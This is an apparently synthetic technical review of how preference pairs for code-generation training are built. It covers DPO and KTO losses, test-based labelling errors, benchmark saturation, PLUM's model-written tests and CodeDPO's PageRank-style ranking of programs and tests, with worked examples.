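# Preference data for code generation: why reliable pairs are scarce and how they are made

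## Preference training for code and why its data are scarce

Preference training adjusts a language model using preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). For code generation, the request is typically a short task description and the answers are programs. Developers do this near the end of training, after training the model on a very large body of text and code and then putting it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers.

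Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a widely used method for learning from a fixed set of pairs. Its formula is simple, but reliable pairs are scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, call this scarcity a bottleneck for coding models, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, call it a major challenge. Labeling a pair of programs correctly requires establishing which of them works, and that is often about as hard as writing the program.

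### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

SFT takes a request $x$ and an example program $y$ and lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in answer to $x$. Lowering this loss makes the example more likely, but the loss doesn't include any bad programs.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the task is to compute the mean, sample variance and standard deviation of a list of ages. A correct program divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of ages minus one. A faulty program divides by the number of ages but is otherwise nearly identical. An SFT example contains the correct line, but the loss treats all lines alike, and the model is never shown the faulty line marked as wrong.

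Filtering the examples does not change this. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples programs from the model, runs SFT on those that pass a check, and discards the failures, which hold the information about what to avoid. Liu and colleagues add that SFT replicates the patterns in its dataset and often generalises poorly to new instructions, though they offer this as motivation and do not measure it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, also uses a coding assistant to explain the aim. The assistant should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should still write like the rare good programmers in its training data.

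### The DPO objective

DPO grew out of an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, on the preference pairs. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

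Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about this problem: its best solution is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the model:

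$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and very expensive to estimate. But the usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference of their rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model at all:

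$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. An answer's log-ratio, $\rho(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. It measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, with zero meaning no change. The margin is $\beta(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the margin into a probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs.

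A log-ratio of $+2$ for the chosen program means it is about 7.4 times as likely as at the start of training, and a log-ratio of $-3$ for the rejected program means it is about one-twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, the probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

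The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected programs' log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 5, even though the chosen program is 2.7 times less likely than under the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the model less likely to write good programs.

The size of each update also varies between pairs. The gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. That weight is 0.5 for a pair whose margin is still zero, 0.38 in the worked example, and close to 1 when the model strongly favors the rejected answer. A wrongly labeled pair can therefore keep having a large effect on the model's parameters.

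In the original recipe, both answers come from the reference model. Data sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy. Public collections of pairs mostly come from other models, so their programs may not contain the mistakes that the model being trained makes.

### KTO, which does without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. If $r$ is an answer's log-ratio, as in DPO, the training loss is, in outline, $\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))]$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))]$ for a bad one. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model.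 If training raises the probability of good answers in a way that shifts everything, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not fall.

This loss compares each answer with a common reference point rather than with a paired answer, so the numbers of good and bad answers can differ. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for the imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ gives a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. To test this, they discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B, a small open model, and the result still beat DPO on the full data.

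That matters for code, where a model may write one working program and fifteen failing ones for a hard problem. DPO must include the one working program in every pair. KTO can use all sixteen programs, and also problems on which every program failed.

However, the same paper has little direct evidence on code. With a general-purpose chat dataset, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%, but raised the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval only from 30.1% to 30.9%.

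### Why pairs are scarce for code

Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. With ordinary text, a reader can say in a minute which of two summaries is clearer. With two programs, the reader has to follow the logic or run them on well-chosen inputs, and Liu and colleagues accordingly describe preference data for code as much more expensive to collect. Even professional users may not make the effort. Copilot Arena, a code editor extension, shows programmers two completions and records which one they accept. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the cases in which the programmer took the second completion, because people may accept the first without looking at the other.

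Running the programs against tests would settle many cases, but few problems have trustworthy tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained a reward model for code on pairs built only from a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, because flawed or shallow tests fail to separate good programs from bad ones and so produce noisy pairs.

Even with good tests, a problem yields a pair only if the model solves it at least once and fails at least once. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of getting both outcomes in $k$ tries is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. With eight tries, this is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 34% for one that it solves 95% of the time, and 8% for one that it solves 99% of the time. The chance is also low for problems that the model almost never solves. In the experiments of *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026),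 all 16 sampled programs were correct on 223 of the 378 tasks in the MBPP+ benchmark (59%), so those tasks would have yielded no pass/fail pairs. As models improve, a fixed stock of problems yields fewer pairs, and the problems that still yield them are the harder ones, for which good tests are also more difficult to write.

A single error can make a whole program wrong, as the wrong divisor does in the variance program, whereas an essay with one weak sentence can still be good. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* that a program can be mostly correct and fail only on a narrow edge case. An annotator who skims will miss such a fault, and so will a test suite without that case. The label also covers the whole program, so the correct lines of a rejected program count as rejected too.

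### Where labels come from

Developers have drawn on five sources of preference data. One is people, who can choose between two programs, as the users of Copilot Arena do. Another is existing tests, written for programming contests or teaching collections, which can sort a model's programs into passes and failures. In *CodeScaler*, a program counts as good if it passes every test and as bad if it fails any. A third is tests written by a language model, which can be used where no tests exist but may be unreliable. Liu and colleagues had a much larger model check a public dataset built with self-generated tests, and it rated only 48% of the answers correct, though that rating may itself be wrong.

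A repair to a program can supply a preference pair, with the version before it as the rejected program and the version after it as the chosen one. The repair may be a commit in a software project or a step in a model's own debugging; Wu and colleagues use the latter. Pairs can also be made by adding bugs to working programs. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the makers of the dataset Code-Preference-Pairs did this and then removed giveaways such as comments about the error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the dataset has more than 55,000 pairs. This method makes it easy to produce many pairs, but the planted bugs may not resemble those a model writes unprompted.

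The last source is a model judge, a language model that rates or compares programs without running them. It works on any program, but when Nechnech and colleagues replaced test results with a judge's verdicts on individual functions, the judge reported too many failures and the trained model got worse.

### How a label can be wrong

Liu and colleagues define correctness by imagining, for each request, an ideal test that accepts exactly the correct programs. Real labels come from real tests, which can disagree with the ideal one. For example, suppose the task is to write a function `largest(nums)` that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. Test 1 checks that `largest([3, 8, 5])` equals 8. Test 2 wrongly checks that `largest([-4, -2])` equals 0, when the right answer is −2. A test-writing model could easily produce Test 2 by copying the output of a buggy program.

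| Program | Truly correct? | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return max(nums)` | yes | passes | fails (false negative) |
| B: starts from `best = 0` and keeps any larger number | no, wrong when all numbers are negative | passes (false positive) | passes (false positive) |
| C: `return nums[-1]`, the last number | no | fails | fails |

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that they reject. Test 1 is correct but incomplete, so B passes it. Test 2 has the wrong expected value, so A fails it and B passes because of its bug.

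These errors carry over into pairs. Suppose a developer uses only Test 1 and pairs B, which passes, with C, which fails. Both programs are wrong. A pair whose programs are both correct or both wrong is called a tied pair, and it trains the model on some difference other than correctness. Now suppose the developer uses both tests and pairs B, which passes both, with A, which fails one. This is a reversed pair, because the chosen program is wrong and the rejected one is correct, and DPO will push the model toward the bug.

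One labelling error produces a tied pair, in which both programs are correct or both are wrong, while a reversed pair needs two errors. Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, independently of each other, and half of the model's programs are correct. If a developer pairs a random pass with a random failure, 81% of pairs have the right order, 18% are tied and 1% are reversed. On a harder problem, where only one program in ten is correct, half of the programs that pass the same tests are false positives, and about half of all pairs are tied. The hard problems that give the most pass/fail pairs for a strong model are therefore also the ones where an ordinary test suite mislabels the largest share of pairs.

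The 1% estimate generously assumes that false negatives and false positives are independent. Reversed pairs become much more common when the same test produces both errors, as Test 2 does. Measurements of how often test suites err on real software fixes come later.

### The benchmarks and what a point is worth

Studies of preference training for code report their gains on a few benchmarks, nearly always as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. If a researcher samples $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is $c/n$. Many studies instead generate one program per problem by always picking the most likely next token, so the smallest possible change in the score is one problem.

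*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems, each consisting of a function heading and a description. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of short tasks, usually one sentence long. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), MBPP prompts include the tests that the code must pass. Both sets turned out to have false positives. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presented EvalPlus, which generates many more test inputs, partly with a language model and partly by mutating existing inputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. MBPP+ extends part of MBPP in the same way. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026)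 reports how much was added to HumanEval.

BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming. Its tasks draw on 139 software libraries, with an average of 2.8 per task according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026). The tasks come in two forms, one with a structured description and one with a plain instruction. A subset called Hard contains the most difficult tasks, and *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports the test counts for the full set and the subset. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) addresses contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's training data, by adding new contest problems over time. Its latest release stops at April 2025, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

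| Benchmark | Problems | Tests per problem | One problem, in points | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 on average | 0.61 | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | about 764 more | 0.61 | *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* |
| MBPP | 974, of which 500 for testing | shown in the prompt | 0.20 on the test part | *Dr. Boot* |
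| MBPP+ | 378 | about 105 more | 0.26 | *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 5.6 on average | 0.09 | *Artificial or Just Artful?* |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 148 | 5.8 on average | 0.68 | *Artificial or Just Artful?* |
| LiveCodeBench, release 6 | 1,055 | varies | 0.09 | Kadam |

A gain of one or two points on a small benchmark is weak evidence by itself. When Nechnech and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO, its HumanEval score rose from 68.9% to 69.5%, which is one more problem out of 164. On BigCodeBench Hard, the model solved 5.4% of the problems, or eight, both before and after training. Solving one more would have been a relative improvement of 12.5%. If the HumanEval problems are a random sample of problems of their kind, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Comparing two models on the same problems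 removes only some of this noise.

Most of these benchmarks are no longer informative for the strongest current models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, puts frontier models at 95% or above on both HumanEval and MBPP, though its latest points are estimates. Published scores support this for HumanEval, where Kadam measured 96.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the stricter HumanEval+. The evidence for MBPP is less clear, since *The Capability Frontier* (2026) has the best single model at 86.2% in June. LiveCodeBench is also no longer informative for these models. The top score on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard was 90.5% on September 1, by Claude Fable 5.1, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

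BigCodeBench is the exception in these sources. *Vibe Coding* reports scores of around 60% for frontier models against a human baseline of 97%, while *The Capability Frontier* reports 35.8% for the best model. The two model scores probably refer to different parts of the benchmark.

A saturated benchmark can also hide large differences between models. Kadam found that Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a university group could train, scored within half a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on HumanEval+. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which neither model could have seen in training, Gemma scored 27.7% and Claude scored 69.8%.

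The older benchmarks still separate the small models used in nearly all the preference studies. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four coding models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+ and between 6.5% and 23.8% on BigCodeBench. Models of that size have room to improve, so a ten-point gain on these benchmarks is informative. The benchmarks cannot show whether the same preference pairs would help a model that already solves 96% of HumanEval+.

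## Tests written by a stronger model (PLUM)

Test-based labels are easiest to get from problems that already have tests. In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs this way from 384 MBPP training problems. They wanted code that was both correct and fast, without relying on a larger model, which many developers cannot use for legal, financial or privacy reasons.

The researchers trained four open models that had not yet gone through SFT: StarCoder with 1 and 3 billion parameters and CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion. Each model wrote 100 programs per problem, and the researchers ran every program against MBPP's tests and timed it. They kept only problems with at least two passing programs and one failing program, which left 183 problems for StarCoder-1B and 261 for CodeLlama-13B. Most of the dropped problems were too hard. Even CodeLlama-13B failed all 100 tries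 on 28% of the training problems.

Gee and colleagues paired passing programs with failing ones, and fast passing programs with slow passing ones. They trained for 30 epochs, drawing a new random pair for each problem in every epoch. On StarCoder-1B, this worked better than keeping one fixed pair per problem. For comparison, they also ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the fastest quarter of the passing programs. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with DPO trained on the pass/fail pairs.

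| Model | MBPP: start | Fine-tuned | DPO | HumanEval: start | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 11.8 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| StarCoder-3B | 16.9 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.4 | 25.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 30.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 23.7 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 |

DPO was no better than fine-tuning for the smallest model but about five points better on MBPP for the two largest. Fine-tuning also lowered the share of MBPP problems solved at least once in 100 tries for three of the four models, while DPO raised it for all four.

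DPO's advantage may not have come from learning to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Both programs in a fast/slow pair pass, yet CodeLlama-13B reached 33.5% on MBPP with these pairs, almost as high as the 34.1% it reached with pass/fail pairs. One possible reason is that DPO reduced unnecessary output. The fine-tuned models often added sample calls after the answer or even started on a new problem, and the median length of CodeLlama-13B's working programs grew from 223 to 348 characters. After DPO on fast/slow pairs, it fell to 116. The gains in speed were small, at most 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval.

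MBPP also has only three tests per problem. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), Chen, Tao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 378 MBPP problems. It passed the original tests on 91.5% of them but the extended MBPP+ tests on only 76.5%, so about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Some of the chosen programs in *Code-Optimise* were presumably wrong too. The bigger limitation is that the method only works on problems that already have tests.

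### How PLUM makes its pairs

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the missing tests. The tasks came from three public collections: 1,500 from OSS-Instruct, which GPT-3.5 wrote using open-source code as inspiration; 1,500 from the Python part of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations; and 1,000 from Evol-Instruct, whose tasks are more complex and often less clear. PLUM does not use the example answers that come with these collections.

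For each task, the prompt asks GPT-4 to act as a teaching assistant who writes tests for students' programs. In a single reply, GPT-4 analyses the problem, writes a reference solution, gives the function heading that students must use, and then writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues requested three replies per task, or six for Evol-Instruct, at temperature zero. At that setting, a model nearly always picks its most likely next token, so the extra replies probably added little variety.

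PLUM then ran each reference solution against the tests from the same reply and discarded the reply if the solution failed. About 64% of the replies passed on OSS-Instruct, 46% on ShareGPT and 42% on Evol-Instruct. After this filtering, each task had three to five tests on average.

Next, the model being trained wrote 20 programs per task, or 50 for Evol-Instruct. The researchers threw out programs that couldn't run because of syntax errors or other faults. Of the rest, programs that passed every test became chosen answers, and those that failed any test became rejected ones. The researchers dropped tasks with no passing program. For DPO, they paired passes and failures at random, and for KTO they used all the programs.

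PLUM trains the model only on programs the model wrote itself, not on GPT-4's solution, so the data is on-policy. GPT-4 affects training only through the tests. PLUM still needs a much stronger model to write those tests, whereas *CodeDPO* (2024) does not.

### Why a solution and its own tests can agree and both be wrong

PLUM's filter catches a mistake that appears only in the solution or only in the tests, but not one that appears in both. In the earlier `largest(nums)` example, GPT-4 might write both the faulty program that starts from `best = 0` and the test that expects 0 for `[-4, -2]`. The solution passes, so the filter keeps the test, which then produces reversed pairs.

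The filter does not catch missing cases either. If anything, it favours weak tests, because a solution is more likely to pass an easier suite. The survival rate is therefore a poor guide to quality. A rate of 64% could mean that 64 of every 100 suites are good, or that 50 are good and 14 share an error with their solution. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many surviving suites were correct.

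Asking for the solution before the tests makes shared errors more likely. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, leaving out the faults that were easiest to catch. They asked the same models for tests, and counted a fault as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty program, and about 25% when it saw only the task description. The tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines in both cases, so the difference probably lay in the expected outputs. Asking the models to reason step by step while looking at the code did not restore the higher rate.

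In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models wrote 57% more accurate tests when shown correct code than when shown incorrect code. PLUM's prompt should therefore work well on tasks that GPT-4 can solve and badly on those it cannot.

Chen and colleagues measured how often model-written tests are right. They asked GPT-4o, a later model than the one in PLUM, to write ten tests for each HumanEval problem from the description alone. About 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but all ten were correct for only 59% of the problems. The errors clustered on certain problems, as one would expect when a model misreads the task. If they had fallen at random, all ten outputs would have been correct for about 34% of the problems. A misreading can make a solution wrong as easily as a test, so the filter is likely to miss many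 of these errors. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites work with worse results, which often found 34–62% of model-written unit tests to be invalid. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still lists tests that agree with faulty programs as a central problem.

Wrong tests can make the rejected label particularly unreliable. When Chen and colleagues ran models' programs against tests written by the same model, programs that failed those tests on HumanEval or MBPP were more often correct than wrong. On the harder LiveCodeBench, a failing program was more likely to be wrong. PLUM has some protection against false failures because its filter removes many bad test suites, and because the models it trains are much weaker than GPT-4, so more of their failing programs are actually wrong. That protection shrinks as the model in training catches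 up with the model that writes the tests.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests tend to cover the kinds of mistakes that models make and miss human mistakes far more often. This weakness matters less for PLUM, because all its programs come from models.

### Gains over rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues applied PLUM to six models of about 7 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. They compared PLUM with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same passing programs that KTO used, so the comparison shows what the failing programs add. The scores below are averages over HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+ after training on OSS-Instruct tasks, recomputed from the individual results. Model names ending in DS and CL refer to models built on DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, respectively.

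| Model | Start | Fine-tuned on passing programs | PLUM with DPO | PLUM with KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

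Zhang and colleagues report an average of 77.4 for DeepSeek-Coder with DPO, but the four scores average 74.9, which puts DPO below KTO for this model. KTO did better than DPO for five of the six models, perhaps because it could use every program, while DPO discarded those left over after pairing.

KTO raised the average by 3.4 points across the six models and DPO raised it by 1.9, while fine-tuning on the passing programs lowered it by 1.1. Also training on the failing programs seems to help, but how much is uncertain. For CodeQwen, the best model at the start, KTO beat fine-tuning by only 0.7 points. It solved three more HumanEval problems, tied on HumanEval+ and did slightly worse on MBPP. OpenCodeInterpreter-CL fell by almost seven points after fine-tuning, which is strange because it was only learning to repeat its own passing programs. Poorly chosen training settings could explain the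 drop, and would make the preference methods look better than they are.

Including the failing programs in the training data was not enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a token to the input that marked whether a program was good or bad. This lowered the average for five of the six models, and OpenCodeInterpreter-CL fell to 38.1%. Adding error messages instead gave mixed results.

PLUM also helped with the other two collections. Training with KTO on about 400 Evol-Instruct tasks raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 71.8% to 76.0%, and training on ShareGPT raised it to 74.6%. The gain from Evol-Instruct was almost as large as the gain from OSS-Instruct, even though far fewer of GPT-4's replies had passed the filter.

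Preference pairs built from CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems that comes with its own tests rather than ones written by GPT-4, did not help. Magicoder-S-DS stayed at 71.9% with KTO and reached 72.0% with DPO, while Magicoder-DS slipped from 66.1% to 66.0% with both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contest problems, with their intricate edge cases, overwhelm the model. Incorrect programs that pass the tests may also have contributed, since they make up a larger share of the passing programs on hard problems.

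The researchers also trained three base models that had not gone through SFT. PLUM with KTO beat SFT on example answers each time, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. (For StarCoder2 they print an average of 62.2 for PLUM, but the scores average 48.9.)

### What makes a useful rejected program

To test whether the programs had to come from the model being trained, Zhang and colleagues repeated the KTO runs with programs from four other models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. In other runs, they kept the model's own passing programs but replaced the failing ones with deliberately damaged copies of the passing ones. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks.

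| Model in training | Start | Own programs | Other models' programs | Damaged copies as rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.3 | 77.3 to 79.0 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 76.2 | 74.0 to 76.0 | 69.4 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 70.9 | 67.0 to 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 76.0 | 73.8 to 75.8 | 71.6 |

On-policy data, meaning programs sampled from the model being trained, gave higher scores than other models' programs in all 16 comparisons. For three of the four models, though, the best outside source came within 0.3 points. Programs from stronger models were not better, and those from the 33-billion-parameter model gave the lowest score in three cases out of four. These runs replaced the chosen and rejected programs together, so they do not show which of the two matters more.

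A 2026 retest found even smaller differences. Nechnech and colleagues used KTO to train DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on its own programs or on those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Trained on its own programs, the model scored 12.2% on BigCodeBench Hard, against 11.5% with Qwen's, a difference of one problem. It scored 12.7% against 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, but did slightly worse on HumanEval, at 79.3% against 80.5%. The evidence for training on a model's own outputs is stronger outside code. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO on the model's own answers produced gains in most settings, while DPO on another model's answers gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

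Training with the damaged copies left all four models worse than before. Zhang and colleagues made the copies with a program that swaps arguments, changes operators, reverses conditions, shifts loop limits by one, removes error handling or alters return values. The program checks only that the result is still valid Python, so some copies may still have been correct, for example if the only change was removing error handling that the code never needed.

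The KTO loss suggests another explanation. A damaged copy is nearly identical to a good program, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of the correct code the two share. The model may gain little from this, because it would rarely make that mistake on its own.

Artificial bugs also seem easier to recognise than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for 42 hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that other models had written, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs in the same designs. An artificial bug often changes one visible symbol, while a bug written by a model sits inside code that looks plausible throughout.

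Damaging good code to make rejected answers may work if the damage is better targeted. In *RAPO-Sol*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three models to write smart contracts, programs that manage assets on a blockchain. The chosen answer was a real contract and the rejected one was an altered copy. Training with general changes, such as flipped comparisons, lowered the generated contracts' average similarity to real ones, from 0.672 to 0.663 for the best model, on a measure designed for this language. Changes aimed at known weak points, such as removing the check that only the owner can withdraw money, raised it to 0.707. However, Wang and colleagues did not run the generated contracts, and DPO on these pairs directly rewards resemblance to real ones, so a higher similarity score does not show that the generated contracts work better.

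Programs that do not run also made poor rejected answers. When Zhang and colleagues used only these as rejected answers and kept the chosen programs the same, most models did worse than with ordinary PLUM, and some fell below their starting scores. A model learns little about the logic of a task from a program that crashes, and models that have gone through SFT already write mostly valid code.

### Harder problems and repeated rounds

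Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on LiveCodeBench after KTO. All five improved, but the headline gain of 11.8 points came from Magicoder-DS alone, which rose from 14.0% to 25.8%. The other four gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Much of Magicoder-DS's gain came on easy problems, where its score rose from 35.2% to 55.6%, so it may partly have learned to handle the question format. OpenCodeInterpreter-DS did worse on easy problems and better on medium ones. No model solved more than 3% of the hard problems.

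The main PLUM runs collect programs once, before training starts, so those programs become less typical of the model's output as it changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried an iterative version, which splits the tasks into batches and updates the model after each one. The updated model then writes the programs for the next batch. They tested this version on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews.

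| Model | Start | DPO, one round | DPO, iterative | KTO, one round | KTO, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 33.9 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 19.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the iterative version is better, but the differences may be only a few problems. The scores are consistent with a set of 180 problems. On a set of that size, the iterative version would have solved one more problem in one comparison and two more in the other when trained with DPO, and three more in one and no more in the other with KTO.

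## Programs and tests that rank each other (CodeDPO)

PLUM rejects a program as soon as it fails one test, so a single wrong test can make it reject every correct program for a task. *CodeDPO* replaces this check with a ranking. For each task, a language model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and the researchers run every program against every test. They assume that a test is more credible if good programs pass it, and that a program is more likely to be correct if it passes credible tests. These assumptions are circular, like those behind PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links from other highly ranked pages. Both methods deal with the circularity by giving every item an equal score at the start and updating the scores repeatedly.

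### The update rule

Every program $c_i$ and every test $t_j$ starts with a score of 1. In each round $k$, the scores change as follows:

$$s_k(c_i) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(c_i) + d \sum_j L_{ij}\, s_{k-1}(t_j)$$

$$s_k(t_j) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(t_j) + d \sum_i L_{ij}\, s_{k-1}(c_i)$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. The constant $d$ sets how much of the new score comes from these results and how much from the old score. The researchers used $d = 0.85$ and ten rounds.

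The `largest(nums)` task from earlier shows how this works. Test 1 expects 8 for `[3, 8, 5]`, Test 2 wrongly expects 0 for `[-4, -2]`, and a new Test 3 expects −3 for `[-7, -3]`. The scores below use $d = 0.5$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 (wrong) | Test 3 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return max(nums)` | passes | fails | passes | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
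| B: starts from `best = 0` | passes | passes | fails | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| C: returns the last number | fails | fails | passes | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.63 |

Only A is correct. PLUM's rule would reject all three programs, since each fails at least one test, and counting passed tests would leave A and B tied at two. The update rule also leaves them tied after one round, but it changes the test scores. Tests 1 and 3 rise to 1.5 because two programs pass each of them, while Test 2 stays at 1 because only B passes it. In the second round, A gets $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (1.5 + 1.5) = 2.25$ and B gets $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (1.5 + 1) = 2$. The scores keep growing because the formulas never rescale them, but only their order matters.

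A wins here because C, a wrong program, passes Test 3, and C passes only because the largest number in that test happens to come last. The method works only if wrong programs are wrong in different ways.

An illustration in *CodeDPO* shows a program's score rising from 1 to 1.75 and then to 2.6875, but the paper's formulas give 1.5 and then 2. The illustration's scores come from sample code in the appendix, which updates the tests' scores first and then uses them to update the programs' scores in the same round. In the `largest` example, this code would separate A from B one round earlier, with scores of 2 and 1.75, and produce the same ranking.

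### A large dataset from one stronger model

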